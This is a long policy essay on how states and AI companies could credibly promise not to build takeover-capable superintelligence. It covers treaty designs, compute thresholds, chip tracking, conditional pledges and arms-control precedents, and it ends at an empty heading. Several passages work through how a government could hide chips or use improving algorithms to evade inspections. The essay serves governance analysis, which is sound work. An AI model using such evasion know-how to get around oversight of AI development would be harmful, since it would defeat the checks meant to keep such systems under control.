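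The adversary would need to know that every AI system it had heard of was harmless and that no secret ones existed. Even an AI that did no weapons work could make scientific discoveries that its owners later turned to military use. An AI might also refuse to help with conquest but help build a successor that would. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to pass its limits on to the next, but point out that this would make AI harder to correct if its developers had given it the wrong goals.

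Similar guarantees could apply to weapons. For instance, a missile might disable itself on entering an adversary's airspace. This would reassure the adversary only if such weapons made up enough of the arsenal and nobody could fool their sensors. Each side would have an incentive to argue for a test it privately knew how to cheat.

### When the promise is not to build

A promise not to build superintelligence greatly reduces the power shift problem, because a state that breaks it starts with ordinary strength and needs time to finish the system. During that time, other states can still cut off its supply of chips, impose sanctions, restart their own programs or attack. A state that breaks a promise about how it will use superintelligence, by contrast, already has its decisive advantage.

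A small change to Patell and Guest's model shows how much this could matter. Let the gain from domination be 1, and suppose that a state's new power would leave a penalty with only a tenth of its force. A promise about use then needs a penalty of 10. A promise not to build needs a penalty of at least q/(1 − q), where q is again the chance that a cheat succeeds before anyone stops it. This is about 0.33 if one attempt in four succeeds, and 3 if three in four do. The promise not to build therefore needs the smaller penalty unless q is above about 91%. If penalties kept their full force after the power shift, it would need the smaller penalty only if q were below 50%.

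Escrow also becomes more practical. Chips held in a foreign country are part of what a state would need to cheat, so the host could prevent a breach by switching them off, and the state would not yet have the overwhelming force to take them back. Sunk costs become useful too if they make cheating slower. A government that dismantles a data center or moves its best researchers to other work will need longer to cheat if it changes its mind, even though these steps do not prove that it means well.

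Forgoing superintelligence does less to reduce the type shift problem, in which a new leader may not want to keep an earlier leader's promise. An ambitious new leader would not inherit a finished superintelligence and would have to start a project that other states might notice. But a promise to forgo superintelligence has no natural end, so it would have to survive every future change of leadership, whereas a promise about how to use superintelligence might only have to last until rivals caught up.

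Compliance may be harder to check than with a promise not to strike first, because victims of a first strike would usually know that something had happened, while a secret research project could go unnoticed. Inspectors' chances of finding one would depend largely on how well they could track chips and data centers. Permitted AI could still invent new weapons and help with the research that leads to a forbidden system.

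All of this assumes enough time between the first visible sign of cheating and the moment when the cheater becomes too powerful to stop. If recursive self-improvement cut that period from years to weeks, q would rise and penalties would again come too late.

### Companies that try to bind themselves

Companies have versions of both problems. A company on the verge of superintelligence might be rich enough to ignore any fine, and its directors and owners change. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, in the offering UA.News describes, it gained owners who had made none of its earlier promises.

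A company could promise in its charter never to build a takeover-capable system. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors and shareholders could later vote to amend the charter and remove the promise. The company can require a larger majority for certain changes, but this does not help if nearly all the owners want to go ahead, and a judge would have little reason to stop them.

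Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's founders chose this form, and OpenAI adopted it for its business in 2025. The form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does not require them to in any particular case. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how the directors strike the balance, even though people outside the company would share the risk of a catastrophe.

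A non-profit owner could forbid a company to break its promise, but the owner could also change its mind. It may also have less power in practice than on paper. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Stronger commitment devices have other problems. A company could promise to erase its model if it crossed the line, but its creditors would want the model as security for their loans, and a government would probably not let something so valuable be destroyed. The company could instead promise to pay its creditors an enormous sum, but they could later agree to renegotiate the debt, and American courts generally refuse to enforce agreed damages far out of proportion to the harm.

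A cleverer scheme would give a trusted outsider most of the company's shares, but the shares would carry no votes unless the company crossed the line. Since the outsider would own the shares from the start, a court might well uphold the arrangement. But the outsider would then stand to gain billions of dollars by deciding that crossing the line was acceptable. The company would also need a trigger that was perfectly clear and never went off by mistake.

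Companies could make contracts with each other, since rivals have the strongest interest in enforcing them. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and the parties could always release one another. Internal rules may still be worth having because they take time to change, and a public vote on the change would warn employees and regulators.

The most reliable way to bind a company is to give the power of enforcement to someone it does not control. UA.News quotes Amodei as now saying that only legislation can ensure widespread compliance. In October 2026, scientists from 34 countries also called voluntary commitments insufficient, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. But legislation leaves the problem of binding the state, because a government that wants superintelligence for itself can change the law or exempt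 its own projects.

### Pledges that wait for others

When employees of AI companies called for a way to slow AI development in July 2026, critics raised opposing objections. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down, and the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who remarked that the companies "could just stop". A conditional pledge is meant to answer both objections. Its signatories commit to stopping, but only once enough others have made the same commitment.

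In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi called on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all other major companies agreed to do so. The protest group Stop The AI Race later made the same demand of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to the group, Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause.

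Sloan writes in *Stop AI march* that he joined a march because he admired the simplicity of its demand. As he describes it, each company would pause if every other major lab in the world "credibly" did the same. Without an agreed test of whether a rival has stopped, every company could make this pledge sincerely and then wait forever for the others. The leading companies are also unlikely to all agree without pressure from governments, so a chief executive might achieve more by asking governments to stop everyone at once.

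The forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge for individual researchers. Each would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab signed the same statement. N and K are left open, and a survey would first find out which version researchers might accept. Those who stopped could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

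Researchers would sign the pledge on a secure website with their real names and prove where they worked. The site would publish the number of signatures at each lab, without naming the lab, so that people could see how close the pledge was to taking effect. It would keep the signatories' names secret until every lab had reached N signatures, so that nobody would have to risk their career alone.

A signature is weak evidence at first, because someone who expects the pledge to fail can sign it with little risk of having to act, much as an aggressive state can make a peaceful speech. It becomes stronger evidence as the totals approach the threshold N, because the signatories may soon have to stop working. Even then, nothing forces them to keep their word, although their colleagues would know who had broken it.

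The listed labs are Alibaba and DeepSeek in China and five Western companies. If each of the seven had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, the chance that all of them would reach it is about 21%. Leaving out some labs would improve the odds, but researchers at the others might then refuse to sign. One commenter estimated that the developers he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need researchers at xAI to take part.

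Researchers risk losing their jobs, and those on certain American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face worse. The proposal does not solve the problem of checking someone's employment without alerting the employer. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised?* suggests that ordinary union contracts could provide some protection through strike funds, limits on dismissal and immigration clauses. The commenter also warns that researchers will lose bargaining power as AI takes over their work, so a pledge that takes years to organize may come too late.

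People who want a slowdown disagree about whether developers should wait for others before stopping. The writer Scott Alexander opposes what he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). He favors working for a global pause, but worries that if the companies that care most about safety stop on their own and that effort fails, they will have left the race. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. A conditional pledge, whose signatories keep working until others are ready to stop with them, suits Alexander's position better than that of someone who thinks the work is wrong whatever others do.

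### Biological weapons and a promise without inspections

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defense. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and part of Fort Detrick, the center of the weapons program, became a cancer research laboratory.

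The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking the promise can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a violation but had no right to inspect the site. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program only in 1992, after a senior scientist had defected and described it.

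Nixon's promise was public, sincere and backed by expensive actions, but it did not convince the people it most needed to convince. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet program who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the American program was continuing in secret. Patell and Guest's analysis of sunk costs would roughly predict this, since closing some facilities does not prove that there are no others.

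The United States kept its promise to give up biological weapons even when it suspected that the Soviet Union was cheating. The promise was probably easy to keep because the weapons had little value to the United States. They were slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists biological weapons among the technologies that people seem to have held back out of caution, but allows that they may not be useful.

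Many governments and companies value superintelligence far more highly than that. Cheating could also have very different consequences. The Soviet program ran for about two decades after the treaty without giving Moscow power over the United States, while a secret superintelligence project might need to succeed only once. The two cases would be more alike if leaders came to believe that such a system would probably escape their control. Grace argues that no deep economic force pushes people to build a machine they expect to cost them far more than it brings in.

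The Biological Weapons Convention shows the weakness of a promise that depends on purpose. It allows members to keep dangerous germs in types and quantities that suit peaceful work, such as developing vaccines, so the same laboratory can be legal or illegal depending on what its owners intend. A ban on AI "for domination" would have the same problem, since a system that designs medicines might also design weapons.

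### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, combines a promise with inspections and a reward. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and under Article III they let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to help each other develop it. Five states that already had the bomb could keep it, but they promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

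In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and Grace counts non-proliferation among impressive feats of coordination. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the explanation. Countries such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and bombs are difficult and expensive to make. But the treaty's safeguards gave states better evidence about their neighbors than public promises could. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Inspectors later examined its records and facilities to confirm that the weapons were gone.

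Inspections have failed when they covered only what a state chose to declare. During the 1980s, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities while Iraq pursued a bomb elsewhere. They learned the extent of the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then developed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. An AI agreement that covered only registered data centers would have the same gap.

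The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agreement with a similar clause would need a notice period longer than the time a member would take to build the forbidden system, and nobody knows how long that is.

Sharing benefits under Article IV gave states that did not want the bomb a reason to join the treaty and something to lose if they cheated. It also spread skills useful for making weapons, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. India, which never joined the treaty, used a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974.

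The equivalent for AI would be to give states that abstain access to the best permitted systems for medicine and science. Suppliers could provide this access over the internet, as companies already do for many of their customers, and cut off any state that broke its promise. If they handed over the models themselves, they could not take them back. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which gives countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants. States would accept the AI arrangement only if they trusted the suppliers not to cut them off for unrelated political reasons.

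Nuclear material is also much easier to track than AI. A bomb requires kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal. Anyone can copy a model in minutes, and the same chips can train a permitted system or a forbidden one. Governments also knew from Hiroshima what they were giving up, while experts may disagree about whether a given AI is close to being able to take over.

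A mutual promise to forgo superintelligence would be fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because no member would keep the forbidden technology. But then no member would have a superintelligence to deter a cheat. After North Korea tested its bomb, other countries could still rely on stronger nuclear arsenals to deter it from using one. States that discovered a rival's takeover-capable system only after it was finished might have no such protection.

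## Where the line would be drawn and how it would be checked

Nobody can safely test whether an AI is able to take over the world, so states that promise to forgo takeover-capable superintelligence would need rules about things inspectors can check, such as chips, electricity use, training code and researchers' work. If the rules are too loose, someone could build the forbidden system without breaking them, but rules that are too strict would deprive people of useful AI and give each state more to gain by cheating.

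Three detailed proposals draw the line in different places. Scher and colleagues would stop most training of large general-purpose models. Aguirre would allow a thousand times as much computation as Scher and colleagues would, but add rules about what a system can do. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, would have the United States and China let AI advance slowly while each monitors the other's chips and research. This plan postpones superintelligence to 2040 instead of giving it up, but countries that wanted to forgo it could use many of the same checks.

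### Limits on computation

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations that adjust its weights, and more operations generally produce a more capable model. A compute threshold is a legal limit on that number. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a system's abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. Their draft treaty has these limits:

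| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | The developer needs no permission |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing |
| Above 10^24 | The treaty bans the run, unless its technical body grants an exception |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model older than the treaty | The treaty bans the run |

A developer doing a training run in the middle band would have to show the inspectors all its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24, so the ban would prevent anyone from training new models on that scale, though people could go on using existing ones. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody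 knows how much computation is dangerous.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is close to takeover capability. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build such a system, so an inspector would only have to prove how much computation a developer had used.

Aguirre's cap is 10^27 operations, more than anyone had used to train a model when he proposed it in March 2025. He would count all the computation that contributed to a system's output, including what other models used to generate its training data, so a developer could not avoid the cap by training a huge model and using its outputs to train a smaller one. He would also limit a system's speed to 10^20 operations per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do.

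These caps are meant to stop a runaway advance to superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that limits this high would probably not prevent an AGI that could seriously disrupt society, so he adds a second line.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine three properties. *Autonomy* means a system can carry out long tasks with little human supervision. *Generality* means it can do many kinds of work, including work nobody trained it for. *Intelligence* means it matches human experts at what it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one job. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in this sense but neither general nor autonomous. He classes GPT-4 as general only.

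The rules get stricter the more of these properties a system has. A developer could freely train a system with one of them, though regulators might want evidence of its safety before release. A system with two would need registration before training and independent audits before release. For a system with all three, a government would have to approve the developer's safety plan in advance, and the developer would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stayed below a set level. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. Engineers can mathematically prove such things about short programs but not yet about large neural networks, so for now this rule would work much like a ban.

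Any system that lacks at least one of the three properties counts as tool AI. Aguirre would also let people combine several limited tools into a more powerful system, as long as they could understand and control how the parts worked together.

However, an AI system built as a tool may not remain one. Aguirre admits that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others. A company might sell a model that only answers questions, and a customer could write a short program that turns each answer into an action and prompts the model for the next step. Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous, but regulators would have to decide what counts as easy. Disputes about generality might end up in court, whereas regulators can settle disputes about the number of operations by counting them.

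### The order of the checks

Under the draft treaty, inspectors would begin by finding chips. They would aim to monitor every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips on the first day, every cluster of more than 1,000 by day 10, and every cluster of more than 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 might take two years. That estimate conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16. An honest country could therefore be in breach for well over a year because it had not found all its small clusters.

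Inspectors would also monitor factories to stop new chips from disappearing. This is practical because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Next, inspectors would check what the chips were doing. They could measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training a model moves far more data between chips than running a finished one does. If they still could not rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

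A country that suspected a secret site could request a *challenge inspection*, and its rival would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The Soviet Union had similar protection under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft partly makes up for this veto by letting both countries act on their own intelligence. They could sabotage or bomb the site after sanctions and other measures, or immediately in an emergency.

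A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice, far more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters.

Aguirre would build more of the checking into the chips. A chip could stop working unless a trusted authority, which he calls a governor, regularly renewed its permission. The governor could confirm roughly where the chip was by timing its replies, since no signal travels faster than light. The chip could also be restricted to connecting only with chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters. Eventually, chips would report their use directly to an international agency.

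### Chips as hostages in Plan A

hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, outlines the steps in Plan A. Countries declare their computing power and pause all new training. After long negotiations, training resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency, in which leading companies publish their algorithms. There is no global regulator. As Rodriguez and Cox explain in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country regulates its own companies and all of them can check on one another.

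According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would move almost all their chips to licensed data centers and let each other's auditors inspect them. The United States could then be confident that it had accounted for at least 98.5% of China's chips.

The plan punishes cheating through Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes an arrangement in which the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and the chips need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running. If the United States broke the deal, China could withhold the messages. This resembles holding chips in escrow abroad, except that the host country would border the rival, and the rival could shut the chips off.

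The threat matters because Plan A allows computing power to keep growing while it holds back better algorithms. Forethought compares the accumulated chips to dry tinder. If the deal collapsed and the chips survived, developers could use them all at once to improve AI very quickly. Someone who already thinks extinction is 99% likely loses little by accepting this danger, but for someone who expects gradual progress and a 10% risk of extinction, the deal could make the world more dangerous.

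Knowing where the chips are would not settle what each country should get. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the deal as containment.

### One cheat under three sets of rules

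Suppose a government signs an agreement, declares most of its data centers and hides 1,000 H100s in an old factory. At mid-2025 prices, the chips would cost about $31 million. Excluding cooling, they would use roughly as much electricity as 1,000 American homes, an amount that would not look strange for a factory.

Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach 10^24 operations and estimate how hard they would be to find. The third column below applies the same speeds to Aguirre's cap.

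| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 | Difficulty of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Difficult |

Under the draft treaty, the secret project would break the main limit in 12 days. Satellites might not detect it, and electricity records would be little help in finding a cluster this small. Inspectors would have a better chance if they found discrepancies in chip sales records, but Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so those records have large gaps. They also estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so the researchers' absence from their old jobs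 might be easier to notice than missing chips. Someone involved might also report the project, and the treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. If nobody did, inspectors could well miss it.

Under Aguirre's rules, 1,000 H100s would be about enough to require regular permission from a governor. Chips with secure controls would stop when the permission ran out, but if the government had removed the controls or used older chips, it could keep training. After four months, it would pass 10^25 operations, at which point developers must report their work, but it would need 32 years to reach the cap. It would probably finish its system without exceeding the cap, so regulators would have to discover that the system was too autonomous, general and intelligent.

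Under Plan A, the hidden chips could be among the 1.5% that nobody had accounted for. If China owned the equivalent of a million H100s, 1.5% would be 15,000, enough to perform 10^24 operations in about 19 hours. However, permitted projects would have far more chips and could use the same published algorithms, so a secret project would struggle to overtake them. If the United States discovered the cheating, it could shut down the chips in China's licensed data centers, but the hidden ones would keep running.

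A small violation is most dangerous when the agreement stops everyone else from advancing, because a secret project has less catching up to do if no permitted system is stronger than the models of 2025. But exceeding 10^24 operations would not by itself produce a superintelligence. With 1,000 H100s, the government could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year, and it would probably still need much better algorithms.

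### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's amount. If this continued, a system that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^25 in three years. The 1,000 hidden chips could then train it in 14 months instead of 32 years, and two years later they could do it in seven weeks. Progress can also come in jumps: by one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

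Aguirre wants the international agency to lower its caps as algorithms improve. But lower caps would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and he concedes that counting operations might eventually become almost useless. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary home computers would become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research itself. The treaty would cover work on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on training across scattered computers, and on better AI chips. Officials would track researchers' jobs and interview people who used to work on these subjects. Scher and colleagues admit that these checks could miss a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers.

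Plan A also tries to slow research on algorithms, but it would make the results public. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic objects that published research could give everyone a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic would let only researchers with security clearance share such work, and would station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant replies that both governments would then know about any breakthrough and could secretly use it. Publishing a breakthrough would be worse than keeping it secret if a small group could use it to build superintelligence, but secrecy would not protect the deal from the American and Chinese governments, which are the most able to break it.

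How bad this problem is depends on how much algorithmic progress needs chips. One participant in an online discussion estimates that about 90% of that progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, limiting chips would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, and the past rate of progress would exaggerate the danger under an agreement. Another participant would restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Both estimates are guesses, and nobody has observed how quickly algorithms improve under such limits.

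### Permitted AI that does forbidden research

A developer could obey every limit on training and still use existing models to design better ones. Inspectors would find this harder to detect than a new training run, because the same model on the same chips might be writing business software one hour and improving a training method the next.

Scher and colleagues focused on training in their 2025 draft because they did not think existing systems could contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that if AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would require more invasive checks. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so an agreement reached today would probably need those checks from the start. Companies already monitor some uses, such as attempts to make biological weapons, but it is unclear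 how much they miss.

Plan A would ban rapid progress driven by automated research and enforce the ban through openness. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this openness because it could help people identify and stop dangerous developments. Outsiders could check published methods for signs that AI was doing too much of the work, though a secret project would publish nothing.

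Someone would also have to decide when research had gone too far. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what was happening but not how they would decide what to do about it. American and Chinese auditors could study the same model and disagree about whether to stop it. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten the limits for 30 days, but both countries would have to agree to keep the tighter limits after that.

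### Science with dangerous uses

Scher and colleagues explicitly permit AI research for purposes such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modeling, provided that it does not make general-purpose AI more capable. Some discoveries would serve those purposes and also make general-purpose AI more capable. A biologist might find a way to train a protein model with a tenth of the usual data, and the same method might make a language model cheaper to train. The treaty's officials would have to decide whether the biologist could publish it. A ban on designing more efficient AI chips would also make computing more expensive for scientists who had no interest in superintelligence.

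A limit on computation can leave room for scientific AI systems such as AlphaFold. Aguirre says that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25 operations, so AlphaFold would have needed about 2 × 10^20, a fiftieth of the amount at which the draft treaty would require developers to get permission.

But small models can also be dangerous, and a system that designed viruses might fall below the same limit. Aguirre suggests stricter rules for an expert virology AI, even if it does nothing else and takes no actions itself. Regulators would then have to judge a model's purpose as well as its size. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same difficulty with laboratories.

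Exceptions could help with larger projects. The draft treaty would allow medical systems and safety tests to exceed 10^24 operations under supervision, but either the United States or China could veto an exception. Each exception would also give a country an approved reason to keep more chips and skilled staff. The hardest case may be an AI scientist that can read research in any field, plan experiments and carry them out. It could be extremely useful, but it would combine all three properties that Aguirre wants to keep apart.

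### What inspectors can do now

Inspectors could already check the largest sites. A data center with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a distinctive building, its own electrical equipment and a heat signature that satellites can detect. Inspectors could count the chips and make sure idle ones stay off. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare, and that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

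It is much harder to show what working chips are doing without revealing military or commercial secrets. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study's estimate that chip controls able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they saw little progress in the year after the study was published. Weaker controls might take only months, and adding secure ones to existing chips could take another year or two.

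Aguirre is more optimistic because many AI chips already have the features needed for a first version, similar to those Apple uses to lock stolen phones. Scher and colleagues think chip owners could get around current controls or refuse to install the update. They may have different cheaters in mind, since a lock that stops a thief or a small company may not stop a government with its own chip engineers.

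Critics of Plan A have called its tracking of chips Orwellian. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends it as a way to make the deal "trustless", meaning that neither side could cheat even if it wanted to. The objection seems weak for chips alone, since even the draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside declared facilities. Tracking researchers and reading what people ask AI to do would intrude much more on private life, and these checks become necessary as algorithms improve.

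### Sabotage instead of trust

States might deter one another without any promise. Under *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), a state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, with anything from a secret cyberattack to a missile strike on its data centers. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Supporters of MAIM think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that great powers are already in this position.

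The approach has a clear advantage over a treaty because it could restrain a state that had never signed one. It still requires good intelligence. Nobody can sabotage 1,000 chips in an old factory without knowing they are there, and the threat of attack gives governments a reason to hide their chips or move them underground. A treaty that gathered chips into known locations would make them easier to watch and, if necessary, destroy.

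States have used sabotage and force against nuclear programs. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on an American or Chinese data center could start a nuclear war, so a rival might doubt that anyone would carry it out.

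The draft treaty is designed to make such attacks less likely to spread. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it had targeted and when it would stop, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Without an agreement, a government might not know which project would provoke an attack. Rivals could reduce that danger by announcing a limit on computation in advance, even if they did not trust each other enough to sign a treaty.

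## Whether the promise should be permanent or last until safety is shown

States could give up takeover-capable superintelligence forever, or only until someone shows that it is safe. If everyone believes a permanent promise, nobody gains by preparing for a later race. A large stock of idle AI chips would then have no innocent explanation, and inspectors could treat it as a warning sign. But anyone who hopes to see superintelligence, including the heads of several AI companies, would have to abandon that hope or oppose the agreement.

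A conditional promise requires less of these people, but the race may resume as soon as the ban ends. This gives each party reason to spend the years of the ban collecting chips, training staff and keeping discoveries to itself. A formally permanent promise would have the same effect if people expected it to collapse.

### Two ways to word a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes a conditional ban, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. These are minimum conditions, so governments could keep the ban even after both were met. The public could also refuse a system that scientists considered safe. The statement does not specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or whether the American public could consent on behalf of everyone else.

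The statement's wording lets people sign whether they want superintelligence eventually or never, and it attracted an unusual coalition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the supporters. By late July 2026, the statement had 71,390 signatures. A call for a permanent ban would probably lose some of these supporters.

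A permanent legal ban would forbid developing superintelligence and set no condition for allowing it again. Courts would still have to decide what counted as superintelligence, but not whether scientists agreed that it was safe. The ban would be permanent only in the sense that it had no expiry date, since a later Congress could repeal it.

A treaty could bind its members more tightly by holding them to its ban on superintelligence even after they withdraw. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a draft of such a treaty. Article XV would let a state withdraw, but other members could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence.

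A condition can also reduce support. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports an exchange with Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. He worried about the demand for proof of safety because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was surprised because he had assumed the condition was meant to win over people like Ball. Zvi doubts that Ball would have stayed silent.

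### Who would decide that superintelligence is safe

The *Statement on Superintelligence* does not specify who would decide whether its two conditions have been met. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, defended this by arguing that people were right to call for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that restrictions on child labor are far easier to put into practice. Zvi, who signed the statement, does not think anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would accept a low enough risk, because never building one also has large downsides. One of his readers asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions.

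Governments would also have a stake in whether superintelligence is judged safe. Suppose scientists agree that it has become completely safe, and the leading country has an 88% chance of building it first. If the winner gets everything, ending the ban is worth 0.88 to the leader and 0.12 to its rival, on the scale used for the race model. Suppose also that a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each. The leader will then want to end the ban and the rival will want to keep it, although they agree about the science, and each can present its preference as a judgment about safety.

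An agreement to share the gains could lead the rival to favor ending the ban too. If the agreement reduced the winner's advantage, W, from 1 to 0.3, ending the ban would be worth about 0.74 to the rival. But the rival would have to trust the winner to share after the winner had become too powerful to punish.

The scope of the judge's approval also matters. A ruling that superintelligence is safe in general would release everyone from the promise at once and start a race, in which developers might abandon the precautions that had justified the ruling. A ruling that one project is safe might give its owner a decisive advantage, so rivals would have reason to block the ruling. The countries could build the system together, but they would then have to agree on who controlled it.

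Disagreements could begin long before anyone proposed building a superintelligence. One critic of Plan A imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about a new training dataset that a lenient Indian regulator has apparently approved. Academics feel the resulting model is smarter, but standard tests don't show it, and the paper is too vague to fully reconstruct what the company did. American officials must decide whether to object while also answering complaints from China and India about American companies.

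The ban on mining in Antarctica shows how countries can agree in advance on a procedure for lifting a ban. The 1991 Madrid Protocol forbids mining and sets no end date. Until 2048, the countries with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty can lift the ban only unanimously. After that, any of them can request a review, but the ban remains until a binding system for regulating mining is in force. A similar rule for superintelligence would keep the ban in place during a dispute. Waiting has been easy in Antarctica, though, because mining there would be expensive and minerals are available elsewhere.

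### Building the brakes

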